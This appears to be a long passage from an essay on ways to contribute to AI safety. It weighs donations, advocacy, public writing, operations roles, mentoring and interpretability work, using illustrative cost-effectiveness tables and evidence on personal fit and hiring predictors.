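The company gives three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer staff. Excluding the founders' promises, which aren't legally binding, the total was about $156 billion at $95 a share and $144 billion at $87.64. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026) put the shares about 45% above the offer price on 4 December, which would bring the total to almost $200 billion. The total could fall just as quickly, which matters to anyone planning to hire staff with this money.

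Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. If it received 2% of the $156 billion, that would be $3.1 billion, nearly twice what the nine funders in the bulletin expected to give in 2026. But the donors have many other interests. Anthropic's early gifts include $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, and KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* describes charities for animals and the very poor preparing to ask for some of the money. Employees can also put shares into donor-advised funds, accounts that have no deadline for passing the money on to charities.

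A donor with cash therefore has an advantage until at least the spring of 2027. A gift of $30,000 in December 2026 can keep a new project running until larger donors start giving, while the same gift in 2028 may be small next to billions of dollars from others. The listing also strengthens the case for grantmaking jobs, since funding will probably grow faster than the number of people who can direct it. An engineer with friends at Anthropic might do more good by helping one of them decide where to give than by donating.

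### Who is still short of money

In the United States, advocacy groups organized as 501(c)(4)s can lobby without the limits placed on 501(c)(3) charities, but unlike those charities they can't offer donors a tax deduction, and many large funders avoid them. *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead* reports that the AI industry spent more than $100 million lobbying the federal government in 2025, while the largest AI safety 501(c)(4) spent $310,000. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* lists the Secure AI Project, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and PauseAI US among the groups looking for money.

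For a donor who saves 35% in tax, a $10,000 gift to a charity costs $6,500. An advocacy group whose donations aren't deductible would receive only $6,500 at the same cost to the donor, so each dollar it receives has to do about 1.5 times as much good to match the charity. That is a small difference for anyone who finds the case for advocacy convincing.

New money from Anthropic may not reach groups that want to stop or slow the company's work. *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) uses Pause AI as its example in discussing which causes the listing will help. Existing funders also have ties to the company. Moskovitz was an early investor, and KSL reports that he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. A commenter under Hazell's post blamed Anthropic shareholdings for the lack of money for pause campaigns but offered no evidence.

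A funder may also reject a technical researcher's whole field. The anonymous grantmaker who dismisses adverse selection has a private donor's money to distribute through Lightcone Commons, mostly in grants below $50,000, and will fund interpretability only in rare cases. The grantmaker thinks that understanding models will help people make them dangerously powerful before it helps anyone make them safe, and also rules out most evaluations and AI control. The money is for theory that might apply to superintelligent systems, attempts to delay such systems, and courses that explain the danger. The post doesn't test its claim about interpretability, and many funders disagree with it. Still, interpretability researchers should read a grantmaker's stated priorities before applying.

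## Public writing, advocacy and running organisations

Research reduces risk only if someone acts on it, and they usually need it explained first. People can do much of this explaining alongside another job. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), by a member of Coefficient Giving's training and outreach team, notes that many widely read pieces about AI risk began as side projects.

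The same text rarely works for every audience, because each audience makes different decisions.

| Audience | Decision a text could change | Where this often fails |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Which problem to study, or which method to use | The few people who need the text never read it |
| Policymakers | What a bill requires, or whether to support it | Nobody turns the idea into legal wording or keeps pressing for it |
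| General public | Whether to change career, donate or contact a representative | People watch or read with interest and then do nothing |

### Writing for other researchers

Chan put blog posts last on his 2023 list and said he would write them mainly because he enjoys it. He still thought that writing something down and then talking to people about it was a good way to make things happen in AI safety. In one post he had started, he planned to argue that several common ways of adjusting a trained model are basically equivalent in theory. He suspected that researchers disagree about these methods because they imagine applying them at different strengths. A reader who accepted this might study how strongly each method is applied instead of comparing the methods themselves.

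Such posts help most when knowledge otherwise spreads by conversation. Chan said that the best way to understand a lot of AI safety research in 2022 was to hang out at lunch in Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, which someone with a job in another city couldn't do.

Chan didn't know how much his earlier writing had achieved. Posts also take up readers' time. If a post takes ten hours to write and 200 researchers spend ten minutes each reading it, the total is about 43 hours, 33 of them spent by readers. The post saves as much time as it takes if it spares four of those researchers about 11 hours each.

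### Writing for policymakers

A bill requiring companies to test their models for dangerous capabilities has to define which models it covers, which capabilities count, who runs the tests and what happens when a model fails. Michael Dickens, who reviewed the field for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, named drafting such legislation and talking to policymakers about extinction risk as two of his four top projects. The other two concern animals. His review also recommends showing decision-makers what current models can do. An engineer who has run safety tests could build the demonstration, or warn a drafter that companies could easily game a proposed test.

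Even a well-worded bill may not become law. California's legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, but the governor vetoed it. Policy jobs can also be hard to get. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, people in these jobs often have to live in Washington or Brussels, and some posts require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law or policy degree. Someone who lives elsewhere and has a few free hours could more realistically check the technical parts of an advocacy group's drafts.

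### Writing and video for the public

In 2025, 80,000 Hours released two long videos about AI risk. The first, which retells the *AI 2027* scenario, had 8.9 million views by December, though 80,000 Hours had expected 15,000 to 50,000. It took about 450 staff hours and cost roughly $160,000 including staff time, or $0.11 per hour watched. The second, about the misbehaviour of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, had 2.7 million views and cost $0.39 per hour watched.

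The effect of an hour of watching is much less clear. 80,000 Hours guesses that it is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. On that basis, the first video cost between $0.33 and $33 per equivalent hour of reading. The organisation has no good data on who watches or whether they behave differently afterwards. It told a reader that it had not yet settled on a final outcome to measure.

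Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), tried to put many channels on one scale. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

The last three factors are weights that the person doing the rating has to choose:

- Audience is 1 for an average person and higher for people with more influence or talent. Most values should fall between 0.1 and 100.
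- Fidelity measures how well a video conveys an important message, with the average video by Robert Miles, a well-known AI safety YouTuber, set at 1. Most values should fall between 0.01 and 10.
- Alignment runs from −1 to 1, depending on how far the rater agrees with the message.

Chen and Abramovitch then divided the total by the channel's costs, including the creator's time, minus its advertising and sponsorship income. They found that good channels produce about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. They estimated that a dollar would buy about 10 minutes from people paid the average global income to watch, 8 minutes through YouTube promotion, or 24 quality-adjusted minutes through a Super Bowl advertisement.

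Much of that advantage comes from the weights. Chen and Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a weight of 12. If the other weights are 1, a channel with that audience scores 150 with only 12.5 minutes of actual viewing per dollar, hardly more than a dollar would buy by paying people to watch.

One creator on the list replied that his score should have been 389, not 18. He had spent $8,000 rather than $24,000, which accounts for a factor of three, and the rest of the difference came mostly from undercounting his viewing time. He added that viewers watch 12% of the length of his most viewed podcasts, compared with the 33% Chen and Abramovitch assumed, and that some channels buy views through advertising. He also objected to weights that made his work about 60 times less valuable than Miles's, since one of his most watched videos is an interview with Miles. An error of that size in the basic data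 makes the ranking hard to trust, though he had an obvious interest in a better score. Chen and Abramovitch warn that they measured average rather than marginal value, and that their results shouldn't cause large changes in funding.

The unit also gives a loyal viewer's hundredth minute the same weight as a newcomer's first. If a video is meant to get people to email their representatives, counting the emails would be a better measure.

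A person working alone will probably have a small audience. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a few pieces of content reach huge numbers of people and most reach hardly anyone. Its author thinks courses and events are a safer choice for most people, because they can help participants without being exceptionally good.

### What people say drew them in

The same post reports a 2023 survey by Coefficient Giving. It asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four most important influences on their careers. Respondents wrote their own answers rather than choosing from a list.

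| Influence | Share of respondents who named it |
|---|---|
| University groups | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 4% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 4% |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 3% |

The six authors received 101 mentions in total, so at most 31% of respondents named any of them. Coefficient funded many of the programmes in the results and found some respondents through organisations that run such programmes, which probably raised the scores for groups and events. The answers mostly reflect the years 2020 to 2022. The survey left out everyone who read these authors and took no action, so it can't show how likely a new essay is to change anyone's career.

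The career stories in the post suggest that writing often gets people interested in AI safety, and that other people then help them start working in it. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, found the AI safety community at 14 through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. He still came close to taking a job at Jane Street, and credits a call with 80,000 Hours and introductions to working researchers with changing his mind. Marius Hobbhahn received a copy of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week of university in 2015, but founded Apollo Research only after a MATS fellowship in 2023. The post's author chose these stories to illustrate success, but the eight years in Hobbhahn's case fit the earlier warning that books take a long time to have an effect.

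### Readers when AI text is everywhere

AI has made text very easy to produce. ChannelNews' *One In Three New Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Writing* (2026) reports that the Pew Research Center examined 10,000 web pages collected in July 2026. Of those published since ChatGPT's launch, 35% showed significant signs of AI authorship. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that the firm Graphite classed about half of new English-language articles as mainly AI-generated. Graphite counted only articles and lists of at least 100 words, while Pew sampled web pages in general. Both relied on detection software, which performs poorly on text that a person and a model wrote together.

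Graphite's estimate of the share of articles that are AI-generated has hardly changed since early 2025. The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026) suggests one possible reason, which is that AI-generated articles do far worse in search than human-written ones. These figures don't show whether good human-written posts about AI safety have gained or lost readers.

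Some places where researchers publish have tightened their rules. LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers read, now requires authors to put substantial AI-written passages in marked blocks that name the model. In the discussion of *New LessWrong editor also an update to our LLM policy* (2026), a moderator explained that readers should be able to treat a post as its author's testimony. If a model wrote "I was surprised by this result", readers can't learn from that sentence what the author experienced. An earlier version, *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, told first-time writers not to use any AI text. SocArXiv, which hosts social science papers, went further and turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Philip Cohen (2026), wrote that it did so partly to ease the pressure on moderators.

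Writers disagree about how much AI help is harmless. One LessWrong author dictates a draft, has Gemini rewrite it in his style and then edits the result. The moderators reviewed several of his popular posts and did not object. Another author wrote two thirds of a long series in a similar way and was happy with it at first. On rereading, he found the drafts basically useless to anyone who didn't already understand the subject, and he replaced almost every sentence. Some readers said they skip blocks marked as AI-written.

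A newcomer who publishes polished AI-generated text may lose the readers they want to reach. Someone who has run an experiment can instead report what went wrong and defend their interpretation in the comments.

### The case for more advocates

Dickens argues that AI safety has too few people turning research into law. His review covers 34 areas and 77 organisations, but it doesn't compare research and advocacy evenly. He chose to focus on advocacy early on, largely because it looked neglected, and did not assess technical research projects. He spent three months on the review and has no background in policy.

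Rethink Priorities' summary cites quick estimates that funding for putting safety ideas into practice is less than 10% of funding for research. Dickens says he made no serious attempt to measure this. He also cites Jason Green-Lowe's count of LinkedIn profiles, which found three AI governance researchers for every advocate. McAleese's figures point the same way, as advocacy groups account for about 7% of the people he counted. His *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* also reports that the number of researchers who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300. These measures use different definitions, but together they show far more money and people going to research.

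As a result, nobody drafts many of the existing policy ideas as bills or campaigns for them. Dickens thinks it would be ideal to spend 10 to 20 years on research, reach a consensus and then campaign for it, but he expects transformative AI to arrive before then. He worries less about passing imperfect laws, because legislators can improve them later, as they did with early environmental protections. He looked briefly at other historical cases and found that weak regulation led to stronger regulation more often than not.

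Even if advocacy is neglected, another advocate adds little unless advocacy works. Dickens is encouraged by SB 1047's near success and by polls showing that the public favours regulation. He also thought Congress might become friendlier to regulation after the 2026 elections. The Democrats won those elections (Reuters, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, November 2026), but the new Congress has not yet met.

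### Objections to advocacy

Advocates rarely find out which of their actions worked. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a grantmaker tells Weronika Żurek that feedback in policy work is so weak and slow that even experienced advocates often disagree strongly about what helped. The grantmaker, who had started in grantmaking early, was explaining why funders hire people with little advocacy experience, and so was partly defending their own career. Policy research has much the same problem, because citations don't show whether a paper made anyone safer. This matters to someone choosing how to spend their own time, because slow feedback makes it hard for them to discover that they are bad at the work.

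Advocacy can also make things worse. Dickens believes that much past advocacy did, because it encouraged some people to build AI by telling them how important it would be. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) discusses a violent attack motivated by the same writing about AI doom that inspired Sam Altman to found OpenAI. People in AI safety condemned the attack, but the article argues that it may have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn fear into political action.

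Dickens replies that advocates have to accept some risk of backlash, because nobody can get a policy passed without arguing for it. He reviewed research on protests and found that peaceful ones increased public support, with some evidence that violent ones reduced it. He infers that milder advocacy is unlikely to backfire, but admits that he has no direct evidence. He also says that some people he respects expect advocacy to backfire by default, and he doesn't understand why. Officials may react differently from the public, and a technical expert who exaggerates what a model can do may not get a second meeting.

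Others object that regulation would delay medical advances, or would slow careful companies while reckless ones carried on. Dickens thinks the risk of extinction far outweighs the harm from delay. He says only that the problem of reckless competitors is avoidable and is a good reason to prefer international agreements. Someone who thinks countries are unlikely to reach such agreements should value national campaigns less than he does.

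Advocacy is also limited by money. Lobbying and tax rules put off some donors, and Żurek reports that Coefficient Giving, which probably supplies well over half of the philanthropic money for AI safety, avoids whole groups of projects because of constraints on its public positioning. An advocate may therefore have to spend more time raising money than a researcher would.

### Operations and programme management

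Research groups and campaigns both need operations staff, and Żurek reports that these posts are among the hardest to fill. Employers can usually hire finance and legal staff from outside AI safety, but for programme and talent management they tend to want someone who already knows the field. Senior staff, such as heads of operations and chiefs of staff, are the scarcest, because most candidates have either long experience or a strong commitment to AI safety, but not both.

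In March 2026, Constellation was looking for a chief executive, and Kairos, which runs the SPAR mentoring programme, was preparing to hire several generalists. At the end of 2025, 80,000 Hours was looking for scriptwriters because scriptwriting was the main limit on how many videos it could make.

A vacancy like this can hold up other people's work. Suppose an organisation can't take on three more researchers until it finds a head of operations. By the earlier estimate, each researcher adds about 0.4 of a year's research per year in the job, so filling the post adds 1.2. If there is a 50% chance that the post would otherwise stay empty, and you are as good as the person who might take it, you add 0.6, compared with 0.4 in an ordinary research post. If the chance that it would stay empty is below one in three, you add more in the research post.

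Żurek heard that many generalist vacancies attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. A reader doubted that suitable people are so rare. Environmental, labour and religious movements have spent decades building organisations, and the Sierra Club alone has about 4 million members and a chapter in every US state. Żurek replied that such people exist but that employers have no obvious place to find them. Part of the shortage may therefore come from where employers look and how much knowledge of AI safety they require of new hires.

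A technical background is most useful in programme management. Someone who has done research can tell whether a newcomer's plan is feasible and choose a suitable mentor. In general operations, they can set up computing and security properly, but they may be worse than an experienced manager at resolving disputes between employees.

### Why research has more status

Żurek thinks running an AI safety organisation brings more risk and responsibility than research, but often no extra reward. In most companies, by contrast, people compete to become managers because the job brings more pay and prestige. Student organisers would be natural recruits for operations and field-building, but most study computer science and want to become researchers, partly because technical jobs usually pay better. Generalists who can't get into a research fellowship often have to rely on personal connections to find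 a first job.

Żurek gives no salary figures, so the size of the pay gap is unclear. She had been in AI safety for only four months when she published the review, and much of her evidence comes from a few organisations that write a lot about hiring. For someone who would be equally good at both kinds of work, the low status of operations is still a mild reason to choose it, because it deters other applicants.

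### Leading and founding organisations

Żurek suspects that AI safety also lacks leaders, but this is hard to verify. When an organisation can't find a new director, one of its researchers may take over out of duty, so outsiders never see a vacancy. In a 2024 survey of people who coordinate the effective altruism community, respondents expected leadership and strategy to be the most valuable skills to recruit for, but they were answering for the whole movement, not AI safety specifically.

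The evidence for a shortage of founders is weaker still. Żurek found no solid data showing one, and no incubator that had published such evidence. She guesses that people start at most a few dozen AI safety organisations each year and that only a handful have much effect. The obstacle could instead be a lack of support for existing founders.

The member of Coefficient's training and outreach team is more confident, arguing in a post that many recent hires at groups such as Apollo, METR and Anthropic's safety teams could start or help lead organisations that train and recruit people, and would achieve more by doing so. The team funds such organisations and has an interest in finding founders for them. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research group Redwood Research, agreed that people who can do this should strongly consider it, but didn't know how many of the recent hires can.

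Technical experience helps a founder get started, because incubators and funders look for credibility and people in AI safety mostly earn it through research. It also helps a founder recognise good work and recruit researchers. But Żurek points out that a great researcher is not necessarily good at management or strategy. Favouring founders with research credibility probably also excludes some people who would be good at those things.

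Someone unsure whether they can run an organisation can test this before leaving their job. MATS, for example, began as a side project by full-time Stanford students. A would-be founder could organise one weekend workshop for 20 people to find out whether they can recruit speakers, keep to a budget and persuade others to share the work.

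## Three worked rankings

The three people in this section use the product introduced earlier to compare an interpretability project, mentoring, funding work and writing over a year of 48 working weeks. All the inputs are illustrative. Some come from earlier examples, and the rest are guesses for readers to replace with their own.

One unit is a small, sound research result that takes an experienced safety researcher about 50 hours. At $100 an hour, that work costs $5,000, so $5,000 also counts as one unit.

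### A software engineer with eight hours a week

This engineer has 384 hours and no safety background. Neel Nanda's *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025) recommends at most a month on the basics before starting small projects. A full-time month is about 160 hours, which would take the engineer 20 weeks and leave 224 hours for projects.

A sensible first project is to replicate a published result or repair code that others can't run. BlueDot's guide for software engineers allows 20 to 40 hours for this, including at least a full day for the write-up, while the table allows 50 hours.

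| Option | Hours × pieces per hour | Would not otherwise happen | Arrives in time | Value per piece | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 224 × 0.02 = 4.48 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.51 |
| Writing | 384 × 0.05 = 19.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.04 |
| Mentoring | 384 × 0.025 = 9.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.96 |
| Funding work | 384 × 0.025 = 9.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 |

In the mentoring row, the engineer has a 0.5% chance of bringing each newcomer into AI safety, a tenth of the chance in the earlier example. In the funding row, the engineer spends 40 hours on each recommendation, which directs $2,500 of their own or a colleague's savings. That money would have gone to charity anyway, so we count only the improvement over where it would have gone.

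Interpretability ranks first even though the engineer has to spend 160 hours learning. In the second year the engineer could use all 384 hours, and interpretability's score would rise to 2.58.

### A safety researcher with five spare hours

The researcher has only 240 hours but already knows the field, and newcomers and funders have reason to trust them.

| Option | Hours × pieces per hour | Would not otherwise happen | Arrives in time | Value per piece | Score |
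|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentoring | 240 × 0.025 = 6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 5 | 6.00 |
| Funding work | 240 × 0.05 = 12 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5 | 4.80 |
| Writing | 240 × 0.05 = 12 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.70 |
| Interpretability | 240 × 0.02 = 4.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 2.16 |

Here mentoring has the full 5% chance of changing someone's path. The funding row assumes that a platform lets the researcher direct twelve grants of $25,000, and that another competent person would otherwise have chosen grants 90% as good. Without that budget, the value of funding work drops to roughly the engineer's level.

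The researcher should also consider a fifth option, spending the same five hours on their main job. Holden Karnofsky argues in *Jobs that can help with the most important century* (Cold Takes) that the biggest opportunities come from full-time work, because people are generally far better at their jobs than at anything else.

### A senior machine-learning engineer free to change jobs

This person has 1,920 hours. The mentoring row now describes a job as a research manager, and the funding row describes a grantmaking post.

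| Option | Hours × pieces per hour | Would not otherwise happen | Arrives in time | Value per piece | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding work, if hired | 1,920 × 0.01 = 19.2 | 0.66 | 0.8 | 15 | 152 |
| Interpretability | 1,760 × 0.02 = 35.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1 | 12.7 |
| Mentoring | 1,920 × 0.0125 = 24 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 12.0 |
| Writing | 1,920 × 0.025 = 48 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 8.6 |

Each grant moves $1.5 million one year sooner. At the 20% annual discount used earlier, that is worth $300,000, or 60 units. Halving this twice, as in the comparison with research, leaves 15 units.

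Funding work scores twelve times as much as interpretability, but only for someone who gets the job. An application takes 30 hours, which would otherwise produce about 0.2 units of interpretability work, and an offer would add about 139 units. Applying is therefore worthwhile if the chance of an offer is above roughly 1 in 700, but leaving a job before the offer arrives is a much worse bet.

### Which changes reverse the order

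The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows which option then ranks first. The last column assumes that the senior engineer has no grantmaking offer. In the early-arrival row, the share that arrives in time falls to 0.2 for mentoring, 0.6 for funding work and 0.8 for writing. For interpretability, it falls to 0.6 for the software engineer, who is still learning, and 0.8 for the other two people.

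| Change | Software engineer | Researcher | Senior engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Interpretability (1.51) | Mentoring (6.0) | Interpretability (12.7) |
| AI arrives in about two years | Interpretability (1.13) | **Funding work (3.6)** | Interpretability (11.3) |
| Others would do more of the leading option, halving its additional share | **Writing (1.04)** | **Funding work (4.8)** | **Mentoring (12.0)** |
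| The person writes twice as productively | **Writing (2.07)** | Mentoring (6.0) | **Writing (17.3)** |
| Agents make interpretability five times as fast, but its additional share falls to an eighth | **Writing (1.04)** | Mentoring (6.0) | **Mentoring (12.0)** |

The arrival date matters most for the researcher, whose leading option takes longest to pay off, and automation matters most for the two engineers. The last row describes work on a public benchmark score. If the project is a new test instead, the interpretability score doubles under the earlier figures, and interpretability keeps its lead for both engineers.

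None of these changes would lower the ranking of a grantmaking post that the senior engineer had been offered. Poor personal fit could, because the post loses its advantage if the engineer's grants are 20% worse than those the funder would make later.

### Why the scores support only a shortlist

Each score is a product, so halving any one factor halves the score. The software engineer's top option scores 1.45 times as high as the next, so it loses its lead if any one of its inputs is overestimated by more than a factor of 1.45.

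Suppose the hours are known but each of the other four inputs is typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction, independently of the others. An option that scores 1.5 times as high as another is actually better only about 58% of the time. The figure is 71% at three times the score and 88% at ten times. Real comparisons are somewhat more reliable, because some errors, such as a wrong arrival date, affect several options together.

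It is therefore reasonable to keep every option within a factor of three of the leader. That rule removes nothing from the software engineer's or the researcher's list. They can shorten their lists by checking which options are open to them, for instance whether any newcomer wants the engineer as a mentor. For the senior engineer, the rule separates a grantmaking offer from everything else, but it can't rank interpretability above a research manager's job.

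### Personal fit and comparative advantage

80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* treats fit as a multiplier on a job's average impact. If the top 30% of people in a job produce twice as much as the average, someone who expects to be in that group should prefer that job to one where they would be average, even if the second job's average impact is up to twice as high.

Comparative advantage also takes account of what other candidates could do instead. Suppose Priya and Tom are available for one research post and one grantmaking post, with these values:

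| Person | Research | Funding work |
|---|---|---|
| Priya | 10 | 9 |
| Tom | 8 | 2 |

The total is higher if Priya takes the grantmaking post and Tom takes the research post (9 + 8 = 17) than if they swap (10 + 2 = 12). Priya is the better researcher, and she is better at research than at funding work, but she gives up only 1 unit by moving away from research, while Tom would give up 6.

This assumes there is only one post of each kind. If there were two equally useful research posts, Priya and Tom should both do research, for a total of 18. It also assumes Tom will respond to Priya's choice. If he will take the grantmaking post whatever she does, she should do research.

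80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* describes how Benjamin Todd and a colleague, Matt, each considered whether to run 80,000 Hours or earn money to fund it. They judged that Todd would run it better and Matt could earn more, so Todd became chief executive. Earning might have been the higher-impact choice for Todd if he had considered only his own options.

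*Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at* objects that such clear-cut cases are rare and that the theory misleads people more often than it helps. Few applicants know who else is available, let alone what each of those people would otherwise do. If a hiring manager can't tell them, their own fit is the better guide.

### How well early signs predict performance

Employers have studied this problem for a century, and their best methods are still weak. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives average correlations between selection methods and later job performance. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in performance that the method accounts for.

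| Method | Correlation | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview, with planned questions and scored answers | 0.42 | 18% |
| Sample of the work | 0.33 | 11% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 4% |
| Years of experience | 0.07 | 0.5% |

Correlations vary widely around these averages from one setting to another. For structured interviews, about one setting in ten would have a correlation below 0.18. And the studies cover ordinary jobs, where performance is probably easier to judge than in safety research.

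Data from MATS are closer to these three cases. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares only 55 to 67 fellows per cohort. It concludes that applications can at most identify people unlikely to succeed, and that ranking those in the top fifth is largely guesswork.

Later publications look somewhat more predictable. According to MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, a model given one fellow who later published and one who did not would identify the one who published 72% to 78% of the time. In the two most recent cohorts, earlier publications were the best predictor. But the analysis tested each model on the same fellows it was fitted to, so these percentages are higher than they would be for new applicants.

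A good research plan is weak evidence that the research will turn out well. MATS fellows write a plan during the programme, and reviewers grade it. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports that these grades correlated with mentors' ratings at 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three successive cohorts, and had almost no correlation with later publications. Mentors' ratings are also an imperfect measure, since MATS found that their separate scores for skill, execution, knowledge and motivation mostly move together, which suggests that mentors are recording one overall impression.

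In *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023), Chan gives examples of misleading early failures. A workshop organiser told him in 2015 that he was probably not good enough at maths to contribute, and OpenAI twice rejected him for internships without an interview. Beth Barnes, who went on to lead ARC Evals, spent most of an early internship stuck on a bug and concluded that she wasn't suited to technical research. Chan picked people who later succeeded, so the examples don't show how often early failure is misleading.

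### What few hours do to each option

People lose time whenever they return to a project. If it takes half an hour to remember where an experiment stood, five hours split into two sessions leave four productive hours, while five one-hour sessions leave only two and a half. BlueDot recommends sessions of two to four hours for this reason.

| Option | Smallest useful block | What a gap of several weeks does | Information a part-timer may lack |
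|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 2–4 hours | The person forgets details, and others may publish first | Internals of closed models; labs' unpublished results |
| Mentoring | 1 hour a week, plus time to read drafts | The mentee gets stuck or loses interest | Which employers are about to hire |
| Funding work | 1–2 hours for a call or a proposal | The applicant may run out of money while waiting | Candid references; why other funders refused |
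| Writing | 2 hours | A topical piece goes out of date | Confidential research or policy plans |

Mentoring needs the most continuity but not the most time. SPAR asks mentors for 2 to 10 hours a week over three months, and normally wants them to have about as much research experience as a late-stage PhD student or a MATS fellow. BlueDot Impact advertises a *Mentor* role that pays $250 a session but requires several published safety projects. The software engineer would qualify for neither role, but could join SPAR as a mentee, since its projects typically take 5 to 20 hours a week.

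Employers can rule out an option. The software engineer's contract may give the company rights to code written at home, and an AI company may want to approve anything its staff publish about models. The engineer and anyone employed by an AI company should get written permission before they start.

The researcher has a harder problem with funding work because the people they can judge best are colleagues, former mentees and competitors for the same grants. They should tell the funder about these connections and stay out of decisions that affect their own employer. They also can't use confidential information from work, even if it shows that a proposal will fail. These limits reduce the advantage that made the researcher's funding score so much higher than the software engineer's.

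### Cheap tests

80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* recommends starting with the test that takes the least effort and moving to a more demanding one only if the answer is still unclear. A few hours of reading come first, then conversations with people in the field, then a project of one to four weeks. Nanda suggests that people new to interpretability spend a weekend on a small project, which he thinks will teach them more about whether they want to do the work than a lot of reading would.

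Side projects can drag on because nobody has decided what would count as failure. *Changing the world through slack & hobbies* quotes a reader who knew several people putting huge effort into side projects that were going nowhere, and who suspected they would have quit sooner if they had tried full-time. Each test therefore needs a written statement, made in advance, of what result would count against continuing.

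| Test | Hours | Result that counts against continuing |
|---|---|---|
| A two-week interpretability project | 80 | After three changes of approach, the person has no finding that someone else could check |
| One recommended donation, with written reasons | 40 | An experienced grantmaker finds a serious problem that one phone call would have revealed |
| One mentee for 13 weeks | 39 | The mentee finishes nothing, or would have done as well alone |
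| Three published pieces | 60 | None of the intended readers uses, corrects or disputes any of them |

All four tests would take 219 hours, or 27 weeks for the software engineer and 44 for the researcher, so it makes more sense to test the two most promising options. A mentor can start with even less work, because SPAR lets mentors propose a project and read the applications before deciding whether to go ahead.

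One test shouldn't decide whether a person pursues a kind of work. Suppose a person has a 30% chance of being well suited to it, and that well-suited people pass the test 70% of the time and others pass 40% of the time. Passing raises the chance to 43%, and failing lowers it to 18%. Failing a second, separate test with the same pass rates lowers it to about 10%, which makes stopping easier to justify. 80,000 Hours advises people to stop testing once their best guess no longer changes or they have used up the time they set aside.

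The senior engineer can test their fit for a job by applying for it. Employers have seen many people succeed and fail in the role, so an offer is useful evidence even if the engineer turns it down. A paid trial of a month or two provides better evidence.

### Specialising while the field spreads its bets

Since the scores are so uncertain, a group has reason to cover several options, but it spends less time on learning if each person specialises in one. Suppose four people have 384 hours each and each of four options takes 100 hours to learn. If they all try all four, each needs 400 hours of learning and produces nothing. If each picks a different one, they have 284 productive hours each, or 1,136 in total, and the group still covers all four. Todd argues in *How can we best work together as a community?* that specialisation matters more when people work as a community.

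The group doesn't need everyone to choose the highest-scoring option. If many software engineers follow the first table and replicate the same papers, the share of interpretability work that would not otherwise happen will fall. Once that share drops from 0.6 to about 0.41, writing is the better choice. When two options score about the same, a person should usually take the one that fewer people with their skills are choosing.

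An unusual skill can settle the choice. Greg Lewis, who did 80,000 Hours' research on how much good doctors do, decided that clinical medicine was not his best option. According to 80,000 Hours, he thought his medical training probably gave him a comparative advantage in research on biological risks, because few other researchers in his community were doctors.

The case for specialising is weaker if nobody else will do the other work a group needs. If a small group has three researchers and nobody to raise money, someone may need to do both research and fundraising for a while. Specialists also lose more than generalists when AI agents learn to do their work.
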